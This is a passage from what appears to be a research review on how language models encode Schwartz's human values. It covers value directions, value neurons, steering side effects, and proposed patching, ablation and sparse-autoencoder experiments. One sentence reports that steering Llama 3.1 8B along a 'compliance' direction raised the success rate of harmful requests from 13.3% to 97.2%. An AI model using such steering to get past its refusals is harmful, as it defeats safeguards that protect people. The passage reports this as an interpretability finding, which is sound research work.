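The first column of U is the shared axis, the line that best fits both directions. The second column, perpendicular to the first, is the difference axis, along which the two directions diverge. If the two directions have equal lengths and are an angle φ apart, the shared axis runs halfway between them and captures (1 + cos φ)/2 of their total squared length, or 80% if cos φ is 0.6.

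The name "shared axis" can be misleading if one direction is much longer than the other. Suppose the prompted and unprompted directions are 60 degrees apart and the prompted one is twice as long. The shared axis is then 7 degrees from the prompted direction and 53 degrees from the unprompted one. The formula doesn't equalise the lengths, so a pattern among the shared axes could come mainly from one condition.

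At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the ten shared axes, one for each value. The first two components explained 72.5% of the variance, so the axes differ from each other mostly within one plane. The expected figure for ten unrelated directions is about 22%, because their variance would be spread evenly over nine components. Within the plane, the axes cluster by Schwartz's four groups. As with the vectors of the questionnaire items, subtracting the average forces some axes onto opposite sides but doesn't determine which.

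The paper compares this map with Schwartz's circle by Procrustes fitting and reports a fit (R²) of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups. If the comparison uses one point per group, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating, mirroring and rescaling can bring almost any four points fairly close to a square. Four random points would reach about 0.5 on average, while ten random points fitted to a circle would reach only about 0.17. The map of all ten values also fits the theory significantly better than random arrangements do, which is better evidence.

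A circle of directions would explain the fall-off curve if an anchor works like steering. Suppose the model's rating of value i increases with how far the activation extends along that value's axis uᵢ, and that naming value a adds α uₐ to the activation. The rating of value i then changes in proportion to

α uₐ · uᵢ = α (‖c‖² + wₐ · wᵢ)

where c is the average of all the axes, and wₐ and wᵢ are what remains of the two axes after subtracting it. (The terms that mix c with w are left out for simplicity. They vanish if every w is perpendicular to c.) If the w vectors form a circle, wₐ · wᵢ is proportional to cos(θᵢ − θₐ), which is the wave in the fall-off curve. The ‖c‖² term raises every value equally. If it is large, the raw score for power under a nature anchor could rise slightly even though its centred score falls.

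We can't tell from the circle whether the model learnt this arrangement from ordinary text, from Schwartz's theory or by imitating people. But a model that only matched words in the prompt to words in the items would not need such directions.

The difference axes don't form a circle. The same analysis also subtracts their average, so a component shared by all ten axes could not have hidden a circle. What the prompt adds is apparently not organised by how the values relate to each other.

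### Neurons that write to the value directions

Directions describe the residual stream as a whole. To find which parts of the model contribute to them, the researchers examined its MLP layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer changes the residual stream by

Δx = Σ gᵢ wᵢ

where gᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed output vector that the model learnt in training. If wᵢ points along the direction for security, the neuron pushes the model towards security whenever its activation is positive.

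For each value, the researchers projected every neuron's output vector onto the plane that contains vᵤ and vₚ, then kept the 15% of neurons with the longest projections. They counted a neuron as shared if its projection was within 30 degrees of the shared axis, and as specific to one condition if it was within 30 degrees of that condition's end of the difference axis. The shared group was the largest, whereas random directions in the plane would give three groups of equal size, because each range is 60 degrees wide. The shared group was still the largest when the researchers kept 1% or 30% of the neurons instead, although its size varied from 5,663 to 36,929.

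The shared neurons also had the strongest effect. Multiplying their activations by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B raised scores on the English questionnaire by 1.28, compared with 0.66 for neurons specific to prompts and 0.03 for those specific to unprompted expression. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a multiplier of 2, the increases were 1.07, 0.59 and 0.43. The shared neurons may have had a larger effect partly because there were more of them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, amplifying each of the three groups lowered the average score across the five languages.

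The term "value neuron" overstates how clearly most of these units relate to values. An automated method for describing what neurons respond to found a recognisable link to values in only 8.7% of the neurons under the strictest selection and 5.0% under the loosest. Some of these descriptions are plausible. For example, shared neurons for security respond to institutional risk, and neurons specific to unprompted achievement respond to personal projects and overcoming setbacks. The other neurons contribute to a value direction but have no obvious meaning individually. They may be active in many other contexts, and their small contributions may matter only in combination.

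Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, found far fewer value-related neurons. They used GPT-4o to write 640 descriptions of people for and against each of Schwartz's four groups of values, then had models adopt a description and answer questions about everyday situations. For each neuron, they calculated how often its total activation was positive under descriptions in favour of the values, and subtracted how often it was positive under descriptions against them. They counted a neuron as value-related if the difference was at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met this threshold, or at most 57 of the 14,336 in a layer.

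The difference from the 15% figure comes mostly from how each paper selects neurons. *Dual Mechanisms* selects a fixed share of neurons by the direction of their output, while Su and colleagues select those whose activity changes with the prompt. A neuron's output can point along a value direction without the neuron reacting to a description of that value, and vice versa. Neither percentage measures how many neurons a model needs to express a value.

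Su's descriptions help test the shared-wording explanation because GPT-4o was told to avoid the value's name and keywords. After locating the neurons, the researchers strengthened those that favoured a group of values and blocked positive activity in those that opposed it. The edited Llama model's answers scored between 4.08 and 4.68 out of 5 for the intended values, 0.2 to 0.3 points above the best of three other methods of choosing neurons. Editing the same number of random neurons had no substantial effect. The test questions appear to have come without any description of a value. If so, neurons found by prompting also influence answers without a value prompt, which is further evidence of shared machinery.

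Most of the effect may come from blocking the opposing neurons. Strengthening a neuron multiplies its activation by 1 + 2δ, where δ is the difference in how often it is active. For a neuron that just passes the 3% threshold, this raises the activation by only 6%, while an opposing neuron loses all its positive activation. Su and colleagues also worked with four broad groups, which are too coarse to test a circle of ten or 19 values. They scored each edit only on the group it was meant to strengthen, so their results don't show whether strengthening conservation weakens openness.

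The studies agree that values appear in the middle layers. Su and colleagues found most of their value neurons around layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and *Dual Mechanisms* found that steering worked best at layers 11 to 14 of the same model. This fits the idea that the model processes the meaning of the text before it selects output words, though the location alone can't show that.

### What a prompt adds

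If prompting only made a value stronger, subtracting the unprompted direction from the prompted one would give a different result for each value. Instead, the ten differences vₚ − vᵤ resemble each other, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.476 in *Dual Mechanisms*. To see what this number means, suppose each difference is the sum of a common part d and a part e that belongs to one value only. If the e parts are unrelated and equally long, any two differences have a cosine of

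‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + ‖e‖²)

so a cosine of 0.476 means that the common part accounts for nearly half of the squared length. The paper's own estimate is that the average difference explains between 48% and 68% of the variance.

The researchers interpret the common part as compliance with instructions. They report that it also makes models, including base models, more compliant with instructions unrelated to values.

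The way the prompted direction was calculated makes this interpretation more likely but also less surprising. Every reply in the prompted condition comes with an instruction to prioritise a value, so the replies that express the value are also the ones that obey the instruction. The difference between their average and the average of the other prompted replies is therefore partly the difference between obeying and not obeying, whichever value the prompt names. Unprompted replies have no such instruction to obey.

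A compliance direction can't produce the value circle by itself, because it is the same for every anchor and the correlations depend on differences between anchors. It could make the circle easier to see by raising A in the formula for the fall-off curve, as post-training might. But this shared direction also works in base models, so post-training may have strengthened it rather than created it.

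The rest of the difference seems to be tied to the value's name. Comparing each direction with the vectors the model uses to calculate next-token probabilities shows which words the direction makes more likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unprompted direction for achievement raises the probability of general words such as "development", "work" and "project", while the prompted one raises that of "success", "excellence" and "goals". With the overlap removed, the prompted direction for benevolence makes "bene" and "Bene" more likely, and the one for self-direction does the same for "Self" in several spellings. Chinese, Russian and Korean words related to the values also become more likely. About 20% of the top words for the prompted remainders are not English, compared with about 2% for the full unprompted directions. So a prompt activates something like a keyword, as the wording explanation would predict,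 but the model also connects that keyword with translations that share no letters with it.

The researchers also tested whether a prompt must name the value to narrow the vocabulary. They rewrote questionnaire items as instructions that describe behaviour, so the achievement prompt said that someone seeks out difficult tasks and sets themselves demanding goals, without saying that they value achievement. They then measured how evenly each direction spread its effect over the vocabulary, with higher numbers meaning a wider spread. The measure was 0.313 for unprompted directions, 0.141 for prompts that named the value and 0.159 for prompts that only described it. A prompt therefore narrows the vocabulary even without the name. Near-synonyms may have contributed, since the achievement prompt also mentions "accomplishments", and the researchers didn't test whether these new directions form a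 circle.

### How much of the circle could come from the method

The system prompts in this research name a value in Schwartz's own terms and define it, which gives the model much more information than a value anchor prompt does. The model that varied the definitions also had instructions to follow his theory. Some of the definitions share words. For example, the definitions of benevolence and universalism, which are next to each other on the circle, both mention the "welfare" of people. This overlap could make the prompted directions for neighbouring values more alike. It can't affect the unprompted directions in the same way, because they came from replies with no value prompt.

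The circle of value directions in Qwen's activations could partly come from GPT-4o-mini's labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled each reply after a prompt that described it as an expert in Schwartz's theory and defined the value. If it labelled nearly every reply expressing benevolence as also expressing universalism, the two directions would be differences between nearly the same sets of replies, so they would be similar whatever the model under study represents. If its labels also reflect the idea that power and universalism conflict, the directions for those two values will tend to point away from each other.

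The labels agreed with three human annotators in 91.5% of cases in a sample of 300. But people who read a reply may share the labelling model's assumptions about which values it expresses. *Value Portrait* illustrates this problem with two earlier datasets, one labelled by crowdworkers and the other with the help of language models. The researchers asked people how similar sample texts were to their own thoughts, then compared the ratings with the values those people reported on a questionnaire. Only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other matched their labels. Only about 11% of the replies GPT-4o wrote to express a specific value were linked to that value in people.

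This is a stricter test than agreement between readers, and the samples were too small to detect weak links. A reply can also express kindness without appealing especially to kind people. But the questionnaire circle describes what the same person considers important, while the labels describe what a text seems to express. Directions based on these labels may reflect how language models and readers think values relate, which may differ from how values relate in people.

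Differences in subject matter are another problem. In the paper's example for achievement, the reply that expresses the value answers a question about getting a higher salary, while the reply that doesn't express it answers someone who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity. The two people want different things, so the replies differ in more than the model's attitude. Averaging over thousands of messages removes the peculiarities of individual questions, but not subjects that regularly accompany a value. Neighbouring values could therefore have similar directions because people discuss them alongside similar subjects. That would still be an association learnt from text, but it would be little evidence of what a person who holds one value thinks of another.

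The ten directions also can't show whether the model separates the 19 values in the anchor experiment, because they follow an older theory that merges some of those values. The older theory counts caring for nature, justice for the weak and tolerance as universalism, and treats the two kinds of power as one value. A map of the ten values may look orderly even if the model confuses the narrower values within them.

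The directions come from averages over whole replies, not from questionnaire answers. Steering with them changes questionnaire answers, but that doesn't show that a value anchor prompt works by moving the activations along the same directions.

### What steering does to the other values

For the anchor effect, how steering changes the other values matters more than how far it raises the intended one. *Dual Mechanisms* reports one such result, on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased power-seeking by 11.3% with the prompted direction and 6.6% with the unprompted one, while steering towards benevolence reduced power-seeking by about 3% with either direction. Schwartz's theory predicts this opposition, and the test doesn't use ratings, but the effect is small and benevolence and power are an easy case. The benevolence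 directions are also more similar to persona vectors for altruism than the power directions are.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, studied how editing neurons affects all ten values. They call an unintended increase in a value "value leakage" and regard it as a defect, but it is the same phenomenon that an explanation of the anchor effect has to account for.

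Yang's team compared two methods on Llama 3 8B. The older is ConVA, which Jin, Li and colleagues published in 2025. According to Yang's team, ConVA trains a linear classifier at each layer to recognise a value in pairs of texts with matched contexts. It then steers the model along the classifier's direction, with a strength calculated separately for every prompt. *Dual Mechanisms* groups ConVA with research on unprompted values because it takes the direction from texts rather than from a model following a value instruction. The paper groups Su's work with research on prompted values.

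The newer method, Yang's own, is called NeVA. It uses similar classifiers only to choose neurons. In each layer, it typically selects the 3% whose output vectors point most strongly along the value direction or against it. If m is a neuron's activation and s is the cosine between its output vector and the value direction, the new activation is

m′ = m (1 + β sign(m) sign(s))

With β = 0.9, the edit raises the activation of a neuron that points towards the value from 1 to 1.9, or from −1 to −0.1. For a neuron that points the other way, it lowers an activation of 1 to 0.1, and one of −1 to −1.9. Because a negative activation reverses the direction of a neuron's contribution, the edit strengthens every contribution towards the value and weakens every contribution against it. It does not add a new vector to the residual stream.

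To measure leakage, Yang and colleagues used 100 open-ended questions per value and had GPT-4.1-mini judge how often the model favoured that value. If Δᵢⱼ is the change in value j when they steer towards value i, and Gⱼ is the gain in value j when they steer towards j itself, the leakage ratio is

max(Δᵢⱼ, 0) / Gⱼ

A ratio of 1 means that value j rises as much when another value is targeted as when j itself is targeted. Averaged over all pairs of different values, the ratio was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA.

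If ten values were evenly spaced on the circle and steering followed a cosine, the ratio would be 0.81 for the two nearest neighbours and 0.31 for the next two, and the other five values would not rise. The average would be 0.25. Both methods raised other values more than this, ConVA by a wide margin. ConVA's leakage was spread across the circle, and for many pairs the ratio reached or exceeded 1. With NeVA, most of the leakage stayed within the same group of values. Steering towards achievement with ConVA raised power, which is next to achievement on the circle, but also stimulation and values from other groups. A large common component in the value directions, like c in the formula above, would have this effect.

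The comparison is less favourable to NeVA than the averages suggest, because the ratio of accidental to intended increase also falls when a method raises the intended value more. The unedited model gave answers favouring achievement 6% of the time, compared with 28% under ConVA and 52% under NeVA. If steering another value accidentally raised achievement by 15 points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.68 for ConVA and 0.33 for NeVA. Yang and colleagues, whose own method is NeVA, also tested ConVA without the component that decides when to steer, so that both methods would act on every prompt.

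A more serious limitation for explaining the anchor is that the ratio counts every decrease as zero. A method that raises universalism and leaves power unchanged gets the same score as one that raises universalism and strongly lowers power. The ratio therefore can't distinguish real conflict between opposite values from the plateau described earlier.

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the broader question from a causal perspective. A causal link between two values means that changing one inside the model changes the other, which a correlation alone doesn't show. The distinction matters because an anchor could raise two neighbouring values separately, without either affecting the other. Yang's Δᵢⱼ, taken before negative changes are removed, would be a suitable measure for steering. Averaging these changes by distance on the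 circle would give a fall-off curve for steering that could be compared with the curve for anchor prompts.

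## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Steering adds something to a model's activations, so it can't show what a value anchor prompt does to them. To find that out, researchers would have to trace the prompt's effect through a network, from the anchor's words to each item's rating. No published study appears to have done this. The experiments in this section are therefore proposals, though most adapt a method that researchers have used on a related question.

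Nearly all of these experiments can use the same measure. The model rates one item per prompt, and the researchers calculate the expected score from the probabilities of the six ratings, as in the checkpoint test. Zhang and colleagues also based their value scores on the probability of every answer on a scale. The researchers then average the expected scores at each distance from the anchored value to get the fall-off curve, and calculate its height, A, and how well a cosine fits it, R².

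The height, A, needs a control because the anchored value is always at position 0. If a prompt raised the named value by 1.5 points and left the other eighteen unchanged, A would still be 0.16. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a study of programs that detect values in text, shuffled the 19 values around the circle to test whether a benefit came from Schwartz's order or from any circular order. A similar shuffle could serve as the control here. Researchers would keep the named value in place, shuffle the other eighteen a few thousand times and recalculate A each time. If the real order gives a much higher A than the shuffled ones, the effect spreads the way Schwartz's theory predicts.

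### Changing the words

The easiest experiments change only the prompt or the questionnaire. To test whether shared wording explains the effect, researchers can write anchors that share no words with any item, or rewrite the items so they no longer name the value.

Song and colleagues tried their rewritten items on eight models without a value in the prompt. The value an item belonged to accounted for 53% of the variation in item scores with the original items and 43% with the rewritten ones, compared with 23% expected by chance. The drop appeared in only five of the eight models and was not statistically significant. The rewriting also didn't hide the values very well, since the models' F1 score for recognising which value an item measures fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. An anchor experiment would need items that hide the value better.

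The same study compared four base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% with the original items but left it at 45% with the rewritten ones. This suggests post-training makes models respond more strongly to values they can easily recognise. If post-training also increased the anchor's wave only with the original items, the growth would come more from recognising the questionnaire's wording than from learning how values relate.

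An anchor with misleading words would test literal matching more directly. For example, "keeping the world's forests safe and secure" shares two words with the item about being "personally safe and secure", which measures personal security. That value is nine steps from universalism-nature, and no value is further away. A model that matches words should rate the item higher with this anchor than with the original one about nature. The other explanations predict that the rating stays low.

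To test whether the model matches meanings instead, researchers could find pairs of values that have similar descriptions but aren't usually held by the same people, and check whether the model's ratings follow the similarity in meaning or the pattern in people's answers. *From Five Dimensions to Many* made a similar comparison for personality by estimating how much weight models gave each personality item when they predicted a person's other answers. These weights correlated at 0.79 with those expected from similarity of meaning, but they resembled the weights in human data more closely.

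If an anchor in Korean produced a wave in the answers to an English questionnaire, that would rule out literal matching, because the two share no letters. The result wouldn't be very surprising, since in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, directions extracted from English replies raised scores on the Korean questionnaire by 1.29 points (unprompted) and 1.95 points (prompted). The shape of the wave would be more informative. Where Korean and English speakers differ in how closely two values go together, a model that learnt from ordinary writing might match the speakers of the anchor's language, whereas a model that applies Schwartz's theory should produce the same circle in every language.

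Researchers could name the values with invented words, so that the prompts for two values differ by only one word. They could begin each prompt with "Tarning means protecting nature. Velding means having a lot of money." and then tell the model to answer as a person who cares most about tarning, or about velding. Both versions contain both definitions, so a model that only reacts to which ordinary words are present would give the same answers to each. Half the prompts should give the definitions in the opposite order, in case the model favours the last one, and half should swap the meanings of the two words, in case the model associates one of the words with something else. The two words should also have the same number of tokens, so that the tokens after them keep the same positions in both versions. A wave would show that the model connects the person with the right definition, but not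 whether it then uses associations, memorised theory or an inferred persona to produce the answers.

People described only by their deeds are a better test of the persona account. Suppose the prompt describes a woman who spent every Saturday last year clearing plastic from a river. In one version nobody had asked her to, and in the other a court had ordered it. Only the first version is good evidence that she cares about nature. If the model infers a kind of person, the first version should produce a clear wave around universalism-nature, and the second a much weaker one. If the model relies on simple associations with rivers and plastic, both versions should produce about the same wave. A third version, in which nobody had asked her to do it but she walks past a court on her way to the river, is needed to control for associations with the word "court".

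### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching can locate where in the network the effect arises, whereas changing the prompt shows only what the effect depends on. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other and measure how far the answer moves. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the method is a variant of causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Some early studies disturbed one of the runs with random noise, but swapping a single word, as with "tarning" and "velding", keeps both runs closer to normal text.

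Two studies applied patching to role-play. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) told a model in one prompt that it was a capable search assistant and in another that it was an unreliable one. It then copied activations from the first run into the second to find the components that represent the role. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave three small models multiple-choice exam questions and changed one word of the prompt, such as "good" to "bad" in "good student". In Llama 3.2 1B, copying had the largest effects in MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP layer, copying only at the changed word worked nearly as well as copying at every position. Poonia and Jain concluded that early layers turn the word into a richer representation of the persona, which the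 middle attention layers then use.

Part of this result follows from the design. The prompts differ in one word, so at the bottom of the network the whole difference between the runs is at that word. The personas also barely affected the answers. Students described positively and negatively differed by an average of 0.0027 in the probability of the correct answer, so Poonia and Jain analysed only questions that one persona got right and the other got wrong. Anchors can change ratings by whole points, so a patching experiment with anchors wouldn't need to select questions this way.

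Suppose one prompt anchors nature and the other anchors wealth, and the item is "It is important to her to be very successful". This item measures achievement, which neither prompt mentions. The table gives invented probabilities for each rating.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Wealth | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
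| Nature, with some activations copied from wealth | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

If E is the expected score, the share of the anchor's effect that the copied activations carry is

(E_patched − E_nature) / (E_wealth − E_nature) = (4.0 − 3.0) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 0.5

The researchers would repeat this for each layer and position. The next table, also invented, is for a model with 32 layers. Each cell gives the share carried by the residual stream at one layer and position.

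| After layer | Anchor word | Full stop after the anchor | Item | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The middle rows are the informative ones, because the 0.98 in the first row shows only that the prompts differ at the anchor word, and the 0.98 in the last row shows only that the model computes its rating at the answer position. After layer 12, half of the effect is at the full stop. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so at the full stop the model can't yet have compared the anchor with the item. It could already have formed a general description of the person, as the persona account predicts. If the model instead matched the anchor's words with the item's, almost none of the effect should be at the full stop, and it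 should go straight from the anchor to the item and the answer.

Associations could produce either result, so the researchers would also have to compare values. Under the persona account, every score depends on the weights of the same few kinds of person, so copying the activations at the full stop should move all the values by roughly the same share, perhaps 0.5 for achievement, 0.45 for benevolence and 0.55 for tolerance. If the anchor instead has a separate link to each value, one might move by 0.9 and another by 0.1. Such unequal shares would be evidence against the persona account. Equal shares would fit it but wouldn't prove that the model represents a person, because value directions arranged in a circle would also produce them.

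Equal shares would be easy to see with two anchors about a quarter of the circle apart, such as nature and hedonism. The average of two cosine waves is another cosine wave that peaks halfway between them. If the copied activations carry half of the effect for every value, the highest score should be for self-direction, which lies between the two anchors and appears in neither prompt. With A = 1.5 for each anchor, the combined wave would have an amplitude of about 1.0.

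Patching can also test the post-training explanation, because a base model and its tuned version have the same layers. The researchers would copy the tuned model's activations at the full stop into the base model and have it rate the items. If a wave appears that the base model doesn't produce without the patch, the base model already has the links, and tuning mainly changed how the model represents the instruction. If no wave appears, the result is harder to interpret, because tuning may have changed the activations so much that the base model can't use them.

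Copied activations can also break the model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that patching works only if the new activation has a structure that changes the model's behaviour without making it collapse. Researchers can check this by adding up the probabilities of the six ratings. If the sum drops from 0.98 to 0.40, the model has largely stopped answering the questionnaire, and a change in the expected score means little. Ratings of an item unrelated to either anchor, such as one about tea, should also stay about the same.

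Testing all 171 pairs of anchors on 57 items at 32 layers and four positions would take about 1.2 million patched runs. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It multiplies the difference between the two runs' activations by the gradient of the expected score, which estimates the effect of patching at every layer and position at once. This assumes that the score changes linearly with the activations, which is often wrong for large changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. A sensible compromise would be to use the approximation to find promising layers and positions, then patch those exactly.

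### Removing a neighbouring value's direction

An anchor on nature raises tolerance, and it also raises self-direction of thought, the next value after tolerance. The effect might pass through tolerance on the way, like a rumour, or reach both values from a common source. To distinguish these, researchers can remove the direction for tolerance from the activations while nature is anchored. This is an ablation. If v is the value direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average of h · v over neutral prompts, the new activation is

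h′ = h − (h · v − μ) v

Setting the activation along v to its average is safer than setting it to zero, because zero may be far from the values it takes on normal text.

The table applies this to the cosine example with A = 1.5.

| Value | Effect of the nature anchor | After ablating tolerance, if the effect passes through it | After ablating tolerance, if there is a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
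| Universalism-concern | +1.42 | +1.42 | +1.42 |
| Universalism-tolerance | +1.42 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Self-direction of thought | +1.18 | near 0 | +1.18 |

If consistent answering spreads from item to item, the results should match the third column when the model sees all the items together. The persona account predicts the last column, and so do direct associations between nature and each of the other values. The causal graphs of Kang and colleagues address a similar question because they describe which values influence others inside a model. *Steering Geometry*, a 2026 study described below, reports that these graphs differ from human reference graphs but help researchers steer a model with fewer side effects.

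The directions for neighbouring values overlap, which complicates the test. If the directions for nature and tolerance have a cosine of 0.6, removing tolerance also removes 0.6², or 36%, of whatever the anchor added along the nature direction. All the other values could then fall even if no chain connects them. The researchers should therefore remove only the part of the tolerance direction that is perpendicular to nature. They should also remove a random direction of the same size, to see how much damage any ablation does.

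How researchers find the direction also matters, because very different directions can have the same effect on the intended value. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared seven steering methods on Qwen3.5-9B. The comparison used a 20-value version of Schwartz's theory and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. Four methods find a direction from the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a vector that makes the model prefer the answer that expresses the value, whatever its activations normally look like. The table uses rank correlations to show how well the similarities between the 20 directions followed the circle.

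| Method | Source of the direction | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | activations, through a sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | difference between average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | search for the desired answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | search for the desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
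| COLD-Steer | search for the desired answers | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Both groups of methods made the model choose the intended answers about equally often, but only the first group's directions formed anything like a circle. The difference held when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, so particular wordings probably didn't cause it. An ablation with an OPT vector could therefore change the score for tolerance without showing how the model normally represents tolerance. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, overstate the statistical evidence because the 190 pairs of values come from only 20 vectors and aren't independent. Shuffling the values would be a fairer test.

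Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the effect on all the others, much as a fall-off curve for steering would require. When they took the steering directions from activations, compatible values rose and opposing ones fell. The other methods produced hardly any such pattern. But they first subtracted the average effect of each steered value and the average change in each measured value so, as with centred scores, an opposing value that appeared to fall may only have risen less than the rest. The raw changes would show whether steering lowers opposing values.

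The base model's directions follow the circle more closely than the tuned model's in nearly every row. This is evidence against the idea that post-training creates the links between values, at least in this model, but it isn't conclusive. The study didn't use value anchor prompts, and a tuned model could follow them better than the base model even if its directions form a less regular circle.

Ablation can also test the claim that post-training makes the model act on links it already has. A good target is the apparent compliance component of the prompted directions in *Dual Mechanisms*. Adding this component to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 13.3% to 97.2%. It also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but hardly helped with strict formatting, which seemed to exceed their abilities. The component therefore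 appears to strengthen what a model can already do. If so, removing it during an anchored run should reduce the height of the wave without changing the order of the values.

A small effect from removing a direction or component doesn't prove that it is unimportant, because later layers can compensate. Poonia and Jain distinguish a component's direct effect, which is what it contributes to the final output by itself, from its indirect effect, which is what it changes in later layers. If a component directly raises a rating by 0.8 but removing it lowers the rating by only 0.2, later layers have made up for 0.6. Researchers can also remove several components at once, starting with those whose activity increases after the first removal.

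### Blocking attention

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers can test a route by closing it. A head calculates a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant the earlier token j is to token i, and converts the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity makes the weight zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one. Other tokens can still attend to the masked token, which they couldn't do if it were deleted from the prompt.

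To test the consistent-answering explanation, the researchers would give the model all 57 items in one prompt and block attention from each new item and answer position to the earlier answers. If the earlier answers spread the effect round the circle, values close to the anchor should stay high, but the far half of the fall-off curve should flatten. The other explanations predict only a small drop in A, because the model can still attend to the anchor when it answers each item.

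Blocking attention from the items to the anchor tests whether the model interprets each item in light of the anchor or compares the two only at the answer position. In the first case, ratings should change even though the answer position can still attend to both, while in the second they should change little. After a few layers, however, the full stop may carry a description of the person, as in the patching example, so the items could still get that information if only the anchor word were blocked. Researchers should therefore block all later tokens from attending to any part of the anchor sentence, starting at different layers, to find out when the information has left it.

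A model that can't see its earlier answers may also lose track of which item it is rating. To avoid this, researchers can replace the earlier answers with ones from another session instead of hiding them. Suppose the prompt anchors nature, but the first answers come from a session anchored on wealth. If the consistent-answering account is right, the later ratings should follow the substituted answers. Under the persona account, the anchor and the answers are both evidence about the speaker, and their effects on the odds multiply. If the anchor makes a nature lover 20 times as likely as a money lover, and each substituted answer divides those odds by 3, then after three answers the odds are 20/27, or about 0.7 to 1. The ratings should therefore go through a stage where they fit neither person well.

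Yehudai and colleagues ran a simpler version without a conflict. Instead of a value prompt, they gave models a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had filled in, and measured how well the links between values and behaviour matched those in humans.

| Model | Value prompt only | Filled-in questionnaire only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.65 | 0.61 |
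| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Four of the seven models did about as well with earlier answers as with a named value, so they can infer a lot from answers alone. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, did worst, although Yehudai and colleagues conclude that stronger models use such cues better. It is also unclear from the results how much earlier answers matter when the prompt names a value too. Combining the two gave the best match in the first four models in the table, but a much worse match than the value prompt alone in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B.

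### Features and attribution graphs

The methods so far require researchers to choose a position or direction in advance. Sparse autoencoders can suggest ones they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a combination of features, most of which are inactive at any time:

z = φ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at which texts activate it. In an anchored run, they might find a feature for environmental activists, one for the word "environment", or one for psychology questionnaires.

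The model's features could help distinguish the explanations. If the model adopts a persona, features for kinds of people should become active before it reads an item. If shared wording explains the effect, features for particular words should be active in both the anchor and the items. If the model draws on memorised theory, some of the active features should also be active when it reads articles about Schwartz. Researchers could look for these by comparing the model's features on those articles with its features on other psychology texts.

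A feature can be active without affecting the answer, and a classifier can also read information from the activations that doesn't affect the answer. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) collected activations from Llama 3.3 70B while it played characters, including on questions such as "What are the primary colors?" If a classifier can identify the character from those activations, the information is present although it has no bearing on the answer. Similarly, a model might recognise Schwartz's questionnaire and still rate the items by other means. Only removing the feature can show whether the ratings depend on it.

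*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used a careful form of this ablation. If S is the set of features to remove and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the new activation is

x′ = x − Σ zᵢ dᵢ

where the sum runs over S. Because this subtracts the features from the original activation, the autoencoder's errors in reconstructing everything else don't affect the result. If removing the features for Schwartz's theory flattened the wave while removing the same number of equally active features did not, memorised theory would have its best evidence so far.

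Choosing features by correlation alone can select ones that match a trait only by chance. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) generated 200 replies, scored them for personality traits and picked the features that correlated most strongly with each trait as candidates for steering. With 200 replies and 16,000 unrelated features, the highest correlation would be nearly 0.3 by chance. Researchers should select features on one set of anchors and items and test them on another.

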